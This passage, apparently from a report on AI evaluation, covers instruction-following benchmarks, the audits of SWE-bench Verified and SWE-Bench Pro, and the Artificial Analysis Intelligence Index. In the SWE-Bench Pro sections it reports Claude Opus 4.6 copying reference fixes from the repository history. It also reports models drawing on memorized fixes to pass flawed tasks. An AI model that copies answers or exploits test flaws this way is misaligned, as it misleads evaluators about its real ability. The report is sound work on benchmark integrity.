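| *ComplexIF*, checked by program | November 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% |

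None of these comparisons includes Claude Fable 5, which led the Intelligence Index in June 2026, so the strongest current models may well do better.

Developers are already training for tests of this type. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI built 1,000 training prompts the same way they built their benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on them also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. Those gains suggest that the model learned something more general than one test's format, although all three tests use rubrics.

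Nvidia's list of training data for its voice-assistant model includes sources named after *Inverse IFEval* and SysBench, a test of system-prompt rules. Nvidia does not say in its report whether these sources contain the tests' own questions. The model's score rose by only 5 points on *Inverse IFEval* and 2 on SysBench, compared with 18 on IHEval, which tests whether a model puts system instructions first when a user contradicts them. Nvidia had also trained the model on such conflicts.

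### What a checkable constraint measures

In the birthday example, an answer containing only the postscript would score 100% on all four of IFEval's measures. Mehta and colleagues criticise IFEval for this, arguing that its makers shaped the test around what a program could check. These critics have a commercial interest in expert-written rubrics, but the flower-shop answer shows that the problem is real.

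Rules about form still matter. Software that expects JSON will fail if the model adds an introduction, however good the content is. Dong and colleagues describe reliably following such simple instructions as necessary for following more complex ones. It is not sufficient, though, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the constraints people use are hard to check and that their own constraints can seem contrived.

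The narrowness matters because a model can get better at obeying constraints while its answers get worse. Obeying constraints and answering well may often go together in models with ordinary training, but they did not when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a model only for meeting constraints. They removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 judge how well the existing answers served the rest of each request. The answers from before RLVR scored higher on both tests, even though the trained model had met more of the constraints. A high score on either test is therefore good evidence that a model can obey rules about form, but evaluators still have to check whether it did what the user asked.

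## SWE-bench: a coding test replaced, and its replacement withdrawn

The program that grades IFEval checks only the form of an answer. With software, a program can come closer to checking the work itself, because developers write tests that run their code and compare the result with the expected one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used such tests to grade language models on repairing real software. OpenAI published a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI then recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July.

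### How a task works

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They kept changes that the project had accepted, that resolved a bug report or feature request, and that modified the project's tests. They also required at least one test to fail before the change and pass afterwards, which left 2,294 tasks.

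In each task, the model gets the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests or the developers' solution, known as the *reference fix*. After the model edits the code, the grading program runs the tests that failed on the old code and should now pass. It also runs tests that passed before, to check whether the model has broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

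The projects have 438,000 lines of code on average, while the average reference fix adds or removes 33 lines. Models in 2023 could not read that much code, so a search program chose files for them. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Even when given exactly the files the developers had edited, it solved only 4.8%.

By August 2024 the best score had reached 20%, partly because of better harnesses. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on an easier set of 300 tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

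### From 1,699 tasks to 500

Some of the tasks were nearly impossible for any model. In one, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, had reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The developers decided to phase out the option, and the hidden test required a warning in their exact wording, although the report had not mentioned a warning.

To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI then kept as many of the longest tasks as it could and picked the rest at random to reach 500.

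Most of the 500 tasks were still short. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty. Unfair tasks had therefore been making models look worse than they were.

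### The audit of February 2026

SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new models. But in the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

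- 49 had *narrow* tests, which require details of one particular solution
- 26 had *wide* tests, which check for features that the description does not mention
- 7 had other faults

One narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams to show each value's type when the programmer had written it in the code. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing a function of that name. A model that solves the problem without creating a function of that name fails the task because the import fails, even though nothing in the user's report suggests that name.

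One wide test comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, zero is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 both leave a remainder of 0. The developers' change resolved this report and two others, and also made the function work when p is not prime. Models were given only the report about zero, but the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the other tests.

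### A ceiling near 84%

If a model solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones, its score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at the time, 80.9%, which was less than 3 points below this noise ceiling. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a score on this test could vary by that much from run to run.

The ceiling is only approximate, because OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, or 400 of the 500 tasks. If all 31 were among the 82 flawed tasks and counted towards that score, the model solved only 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. A model could therefore score close to the ceiling without solving all the sound tasks.

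The 59.4% also applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. OpenAI's figure rests on a closer examination of the tasks most likely to be faulty and does not cover the other 362, which o3 solved reliably. The tests for those tasks can clearly be passed, though some may be too lenient.

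### Probing for remembered fixes

OpenAI also looked for contamination, a likely problem because the projects and their fixes were public. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues had found little sign of it. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of tasks from before 2023 and 4.23% of later ones. But it solved so few tasks that a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

For the new check, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task. GPT-5 was given the task's description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A separate AI judge rated how much specific information the answers contained.

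All three models reproduced the fix or details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many fixes each model had memorized. GPT-5 could also have revealed part of an answer in its questions, although another AI judge checked for this and people reviewed the published examples. Some fixes are also easy to guess. One task requires that a login function not search the database when the username is missing, and the obvious solution is to stop early. GPT-5.2 also reproduced a check for a missing password, which is somewhat better evidence of memorization.

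Memory matters most when a task is flawed. One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, has tests that require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail, recalled from training, that Django had added the option around version 4.1. A task that no model can solve lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but a task that requires remembering the project's later code favours whichever model remembers more of it.

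OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same.

### SWE-Bench Pro

As a replacement, OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), which Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, had released in September 2025. The test has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in four programming languages. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks, kept 858 secret to check for overfitting later, and built the other 276 from private code bought from start-ups.

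SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come only from projects with *copyleft* licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The team expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. When OpenAI repeated its memory check on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and weaker signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

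The tasks are also larger. The average reference fix changes 107 lines in about four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed.

To deal with narrow tests, Scale AI had people rewrite the descriptions, add a list of requirements and, where necessary, name the functions that the tests call. That would have solved the problem with `get_annotation`. Without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so most of its successes depended on information missing from the rewritten descriptions.

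GPT-5 scored 15.7% on the start-ups' private code. Its score on the public projects may have been higher because its training data included them, but the private code may also be harder to work with.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

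Part of that rise came from changes in how the models were tested. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score on a medium reasoning setting, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. On the high setting it scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% under looser ones. Looser limits alone could therefore account for about 16 of the 57 points.

Companies also tend to use harnesses that suit their own models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), compares several harnesses. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command-line harness and 54.7% with OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. For GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, the choice of harness changed the score by almost 15 points.

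### The second audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, classified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

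Some tasks had tests that were too strict, or so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Others had descriptions that left out requirements or misled the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The description specifies a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

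Deng and colleagues had written that people verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable. The audit suggests that this often failed, though its exact figures are uncertain. The engineers saw only tasks the filter had flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. A sample of unflagged tasks would have shown how often they called an ordinary task broken, and might also have revealed faults the filter missed.

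OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, but did not name a replacement.

### Scores above the ceiling

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only sound tasks cannot score much above 70%. Yet the best score was already 80.3% when OpenAI published the audit, and scores on both tests have risen since. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page from a company that sells services for coding agents, lists the scores that developers report for their own models. The highest are 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified and 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The last row below shows how many flawed tasks those two models must have passed, even if they also solved every sound one:

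| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agent-assisted review | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers' review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Score from sound tasks alone | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score at the time of the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Best later score | 95.0% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Flawed tasks passed, at least | 57 | 126 | 175 |

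Lenient tests explain part of this, because they make a task easier to pass. They were the fault the engineers chose most often for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the public set. Excluding those tasks leaves about 180 broken ones and raises the ceiling from 65.9% to 75.4%. With the same correction, the agent-assisted review gives a ceiling of 76.7%. Both ceilings are still below 80.3%.

Models must therefore have passed some tests that the auditors thought a correct solution would fail. A model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from how the rest of the project is written, as an engineer who knows the project well might. It can also remember the requirement from training, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. Some of the tasks may be less broken than the auditors thought.

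Models could also copy the answer, because the test environment for SWE-Bench Pro contained the project's full history, including the later fix. Morph cites a user's report that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in that history in 21 of 100 tasks. Datacurve, a company with a rival test, DeepSWE, reported the same behaviour in more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for it.

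When CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. This suggests that copying did not inflate Anthropic's figure for that model, though the harnesses may have differed. The comparison does not cover the later scores of 80% and above.

### An auditor with its own models

OpenAI competes on both of the tests it audited, and Anthropic's models led on both. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. By July the gap was much larger on SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%. OpenAI published its second audit on 8 July, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes.

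OpenAI therefore had a reason to discredit the tests, but anyone can check much of its evidence because the tasks are public. For example, the pylint test imports a function that the report never mentions. Epoch AI also now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". In August 2026 a user reported a SWE-Bench Pro task for Navidrome, a music server, in which a written requirement contradicts the test. Datacurve, which also has a competing product, found that the SWE-Bench Pro tests accepted incorrect solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

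Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in mid-June because models were copying fixes. The change moved OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73.

### A revised test and fewer published scores

Scale AI released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro on 22 September 2026, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's audit. According to Morph, the new version has 642 validated public tasks, 89 fewer than the first. Models now work without internet access, and the grading program runs their solutions in a fresh environment.

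The reduction is much smaller than the 200 to 249 tasks that OpenAI's reviews classified as broken, so Scale AI must have repaired the others or considered them sound. Scale AI reports that the developers' own fixes pass the tests for all 642 tasks. This shows that the tests run properly, but not that they are fair to other solutions, because the developers' fix passes even a narrow test. The pylint fix, for example, contains the function that its test imports.

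The SWE-bench website still describes the tasks in the Verified set as solvable from the information given, as it did before OpenAI's first audit.

Neither test now gives a complete comparison of the leading models. Scale AI runs the models itself for Scale Labs' SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the top score there, 61.5%, but the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are missing. On SWE-bench Verified, the models ranked 8th to 15th are within 0.6 percentage points of one another, or three tasks.

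Developers have become selective about which results they publish. OpenAI has reported no score on either test for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported a SWE-Bench Pro score for Claude Opus 5.5 but none for Claude Fable 5.1. The Chinese company Z.ai reported results for GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench instead. Artificial Analysis has since dropped DeepSWE as well, and its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* now lists FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and a test of answering questions about code.

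## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: a test suite rebuilt every few months

Artificial Analysis also keeps replacing the tests in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks. The firm runs the models itself under the same conditions, so a developer cannot choose a flattering set-up. Between August 2025 and October 2026 it changed the set of tests eight times. The version history that Artificial Analysis publishes dates each change, and the firm's announcements explain some of them:

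| Date and version | Left | Entered | Stated reason for the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025, v2.1 | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | IFBench, AIME 2025 | None in the version history |
| 6 August 2025, v2.2 | – | AA-LCR (long documents) | – |
| 2 September 2025, v3.0 | – | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom (customer support) | – |
| January 2026, v4.0 | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge), CritPt (research physics) | More room at the top of the scale |
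| 16 June 2026, v4.1 | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench saturated; harder and more realistic versions of the other two |
| 4 September 2026, v4.2 | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | Saturated |
| 7 September 2026, v4.3 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA (office software) | Harder tasks; broader work and a private test set |
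| 27 October 2026, v5.0 | Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode (scientific programming), AA-LCR, GDPval-AA | HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | Revised versions replaced the first two |

The only change in version 5.0.1, in November 2026, was to regrade the physics test. By then, the index had dropped six of the ten tests in January's v4.0 and replaced the other four with newer versions.

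### How long the tests lasted

AIME 2025 stayed in the index for five months. IFBench lasted ten months, and GDPval-AA lasted almost as long and was revised twice in that time. Terminal-Bench Hard lasted nine and a half months, but its successor, Terminal-Bench 2.1, was removed after 83 days. AA-LCR lasted almost 15 months, the longest of any test that both entered and left the index in this period.

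A test can leave the index long before it saturates. In the summer of 2026, the blogger datamager estimated when the best models would pass 90% on each test in the index. They had already done so on GPQA, and he estimated they would do so on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in about October and on τ³-Banking and SciCode after 2028. Artificial Analysis had dropped all four tests by the end of October 2026. It dropped τ³-Banking because it wanted to cover a wider range of office work and use questions that developers had not seen.

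A test may stay in use after it leaves the index. Artificial Analysis still publishes separate GPQA Diamond scores for new models, as it does for IFBench, but it has stopped reporting MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 altogether.

### GDPval and its AI-judged version

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to test whether models could do work that people are paid for. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks, each of which calls for a finished piece of work, such as a report, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. Expert graders compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 beat or tied the professionals on 70.9% of the tasks. OpenAI described these tasks as well specified, so they don't test finding out what the client wants, which is part of many jobs.

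GDPval-AA uses the 220 tasks OpenAI has published but replaces the expert graders with AI judges. Each tested model works in Stirrup, the firm's own harness, where it can run code, search the web and open files, and submits one or more files. A judge ranks two models' submissions for the same task without seeing the models' names. The firm converts these rankings into ratings on the Elo scale.

In June 2026 it set the rating of human experts' work at 1,000. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818 on that scale. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the judges should prefer its work to the experts' in

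1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)) ≈ 99%

of comparisons. That is far more lopsided than the human graders' verdict on GPT-5.2. Claude Fable 5 is a newer and stronger model, but AI judges may also prefer the work of AI models to that of people. Expert graders would have to compare the same files to find out how much each explanation contributes. In September the firm stopped using human work to fix the scale and set DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, at 1,600 instead.

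GDPval-AA had the largest weight in v4.1, at 20%. The firm halved that weight when it added AA-Briefcase, its own test of office work. It then removed GDPval-AA in v5.0.

### Projects, code changes and terminal work

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four business projects, each lasting several simulated weeks. The model has to find what it needs among thousands of files, such as chat logs, interview transcripts and spreadsheets, without internet access. It does each task in a separate run and may receive a standard version of the earlier work for tasks in later weeks, so an early mistake does not affect later tasks. This makes scores easier to compare, but it means the benchmark does not test how a model handles the consequences of its own earlier decisions, as people on a long project must.

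FrontierCode 2.0, made by Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, tests whether models can make changes to real open-source projects that the maintainers would accept. Its 132 tasks are private and graded with hidden tests and a rubric. An attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check or if a scanning program finds that the model looked up the solution, a problem that had affected SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 46%, ahead of three models with 42%. With 132 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points, so that lead could easily be due to chance.

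Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 public command-line tasks in fields such as software, machine learning and security. A model gets credit for a task only if it passes all the task's tests. In September, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so few tasks, a lead has to be about 12 points to be significant, so Astra was clearly ahead of Sol but not of Fable. By late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led with 67%.

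The firm has also made CritPt, an older test, harder by removing the problems that models had mastered. GPT-5.2 led the original version with 11.5% in January 2026. By autumn, CritPt had a corrected second version with 70 problems, and seven leading models could solve 30 of them on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) now counts only the other 40, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 72%. If Astra also solves the 30 easier problems every time, its score on all 70 is about 84%. Some of the rise since January comes from corrections to the problems and from letting models run code.

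Leaving out those 30 problems cannot change the order of the seven models, but it multiplies the gaps between their scores by 70/40, so a 4-point gap becomes 7 points. The wider gap is hardly any stronger as evidence of a difference between the models, because all seven had scored the same on the omitted problems.

### Pairwise preference returns

GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase added pairwise comparison, the method used in Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, to the index. Judges compare finished files instead of chat replies. In AA-Briefcase, they choose separately which submission has the deeper analysis and which is better presented. They also check each submission against pass-or-fail criteria, and the firm combines the three results into one Elo rating.

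The pairwise panel consists of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The firm draws one of them to judge each pair and spreads the comparisons evenly among the three, which limits the effect of any single judge's preferences. A panel of slightly older models checks the criteria, and each criterion always has the same judge, so that all models face the same standard.

Since September the firm has fitted the ratings with Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for judges' mistakes. In its usual form, the probability that a judge prefers A is

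q · P + (1 − q) · (1 − P),

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is better and q is the chance that the judge reports the better one. Suppose A should win 80% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time. A then wins 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of the verdicts. The ordinary formula would read that as a lead of about 180 points, while Crowd-BT recovers the true lead of about 240. The correction spreads the models out but mostly keeps their order. It cannot remove a preference that all the judges share, such as a liking for a certain layout.

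To include an Elo rating in an average of percentages, the firm converts it to

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

with 0 and 1 as the limits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led AA-Briefcase with 1,812 points in October, which converts to 65.6% and contributes 9.8 points to its index score, since the test has a weight of 15%. The firm freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so that later arrivals don't change its score.

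### More private questions

Tests with private questions or answers made up 18% of the index in v4.1, 40% in v4.2, 45% in v4.3 and 60% in v5.0. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that held-out test sets make it harder for AI companies to game the evaluations.

The firm applied the same reasoning to AA-Omniscience, which tests how well a model recalls facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The firm removed saturated questions and 600 others it had published as a sample, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000.

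To test a commercial model, the firm has to send even its private questions to the company that runs the model, though it can withhold the answers. Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI could show what was wrong with individual SWE-Bench Pro tasks because they were public, but for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, outsiders have only the samples that the firm publishes.

### Lower scores for the same models

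Every change of tests also changes what a given score means. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points on 6 August 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A month later the same model had 51. Other models fell by similar amounts:

| Model | v4.1 or v4.1.1, June to August 2026 | v4.3, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

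The order of these three stayed the same. But comparing Opus 5's August score with GPT-6 Astra's September score of 53 would make the newer model look much worse, even though it was 2 points ahead on the same tests. According to datamager, the top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although models had improved a great deal in between.

Artificial Analysis had held back updates to keep the index stable during several major launches, but stopped doing so because models were improving so fast. By mid-July, the top three models were within three points of one another, and six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

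A new mix of tests can also change the gap between models' scores. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on v4.3 and 12 points behind on v5.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. (Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights.) Two of the new tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. On HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude scored 68% and Kimi 37%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, they scored 59% and 34%. Kimi came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so someone who cared mainly about that test would have chosen Kimi instead.

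Older models tend to drop out of the comparison after an update. In *AA Intelligence Index*, a guide to the scores in a public gallery of model designs, Raschka (2026) counted 87 models in the gallery with a page on the firm's site. Only 15 of them had a total score on v5.0 six days after its launch.

### Putting different tests on one scale

School examiners solved a similar problem long ago. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, has new questions every year, but its scores remain comparable because examiners use *item response theory*, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Examiners can then attribute low scores on a hard new test to its difficulty rather than to a decline in ability.

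Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the idea to whole benchmarks. A model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, the model's capability is 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second benchmark is 20 points harder. Now suppose model A has been tested only on the first and model B only on the second, and both scored 60%. Each model's capability is about 4 points above the difficulty of its own benchmark, so B is 20 points more capable than A, even though they were never tested on the same benchmark.

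A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from many overlapping results. The slopes can differ a lot. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The two are equally difficult, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of nearly equal capability, but only within a narrow range.

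Epoch AI uses this method for its Capabilities Index, which started with nearly 40 benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Epoch AI refits all the scores when new results arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly. Artificial Analysis launched its own linked scale, the Progress Index, together with v5.0. According to Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index also uses item response theory, to compare models released years apart. The Intelligence Index remains the firm's measure of what models can do on current tasks.

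A linked scale still depends on the scores that go into it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* acknowledges that overfitting can make a model appear more capable than it is, and that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite excelling in its field. The formula also needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests with Elo ratings.

The order of models on such a scale is more reliable than the distances between them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale to measure how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI falls. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation with the original was 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in price by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of 0.73. Epoch AI intends 10 points to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on its scale,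 and Zhu's result is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation.

### Weights, judges and commercial ties

Artificial Analysis decides how much each test counts. In v5.0, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up 25% of the index. Three months earlier, the main categories were agents (34%), coding (24%), scientific reasoning (24%) and general tasks (18%). Neither set of weights is based on a measurement of how people use models, and a different choice could matter at the top of the ranking. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. It scored 4 points higher on FrontierCode and 4 points lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving 10% of the total weight from the first test to the second would have cut its lead by 0.8 points.

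That lead was too small to mean much in any case. VentureBeat reported in January that the firm put the margin of error of an index score at less than 1 point either way. That estimate is based on repeated runs, so it leaves out the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Several heavily weighted tests now have between 40 and 132 tasks, and their standard errors alone give the total score a standard error of about 1.5 points. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a lead must be roughly 3 points to be statistically significant. The firm does not claim that the index suits every purpose, and it publishes the score on each test, so readers can apply their own weights.

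AI models help grade tests that make up 60% of v5.0. Much of this grading is fairly simple, such as checking whether an answer matches a reference, but changing the grader can still change scores. In August the firm switched to a newer grader for three tests and updated τ³-Banking at the same time. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Sometimes the firm has to replace a grader, as when Google withdrew the Gemini model that judged GDPval-AA.

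The firm says it chose the new grader for its agreement with human judgment and uses panels to reduce bias towards any one model family. But all the judges on the AA-Briefcase panels come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If they favour their own families, as some earlier judges did, each of those companies benefits from one judge in three, while Meta and Moonshot benefit from none.

Artificial Analysis also does business with the industry it ranks. *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the firm's home page, advertises a tool for building custom benchmarks. IBM and Nvidia, which make language models, are among the launch partners of the security ranking that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in September. In November the firm launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind. It also owns AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together make up 30% of the index. None of this is evidence that the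 firm has favoured anyone. Its defence is that it tests all models by the same published method, and datamager, who criticises the version changes, praises it for running everything itself and publishing the individual results.

Few others could easily repeat the work, because running the tests has become expensive. With GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the average task cost $3.26 on v4.3 and $6.24 on v5.0. Among the ten highest-scoring models on v5.0, the average ranged from $0.96 to $13.04. The firm publishes these costs beside the scores, so buyers can see that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04. The reasoning setting can matter more than the choice of company, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest setting.

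## How new evaluations are validated

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro ten months after its release. Many tests leave the Intelligence Index sooner than that, so such an audit can come too late to help anyone. Benchmark makers can run several checks for faults before release, but each catches only some faults.

### Review by independent experts

The simplest check is to ask experts who did not write the tasks whether the tasks are realistic and fair. If two experts judge each task separately, the benchmark's developers can also see how much the verdict depends on the reviewer.

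For *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers in an organisation, two reviewers read each of 99 tasks. They called the situation realistic in 178 of 198 reviews and agreed with each other on about 86% of the tasks. But two people who say yes that often would agree on about 82% of the tasks even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only

(0.859 − 0.818) / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 0.22.

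When one reviewer called a task unrealistic, the other agreed only 30% of the time, so the reviews are poor evidence of which tasks look unrealistic. They are still good evidence that most of the tasks look realistic.

When benchmark makers check an AI judge against an expert, high agreement can mislead if the expert failed few items. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of biological image analysis, the judge agreed with the expert on 97% of the 221 most critical items. The expert had marked only eight as failed, and the judge caught four of them. A judge that passed every item would have agreed 96% of the time.

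Experts can also overlook the same fault. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, had the approval of nine specialists and had passed several rounds of review. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reported 12 defects in it, which the benchmark's makers confirmed. In one task, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads another. Tu, Wang and colleagues think people who know the solution take its choices for granted and miss what the instructions leave out.

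### AI models as auditors

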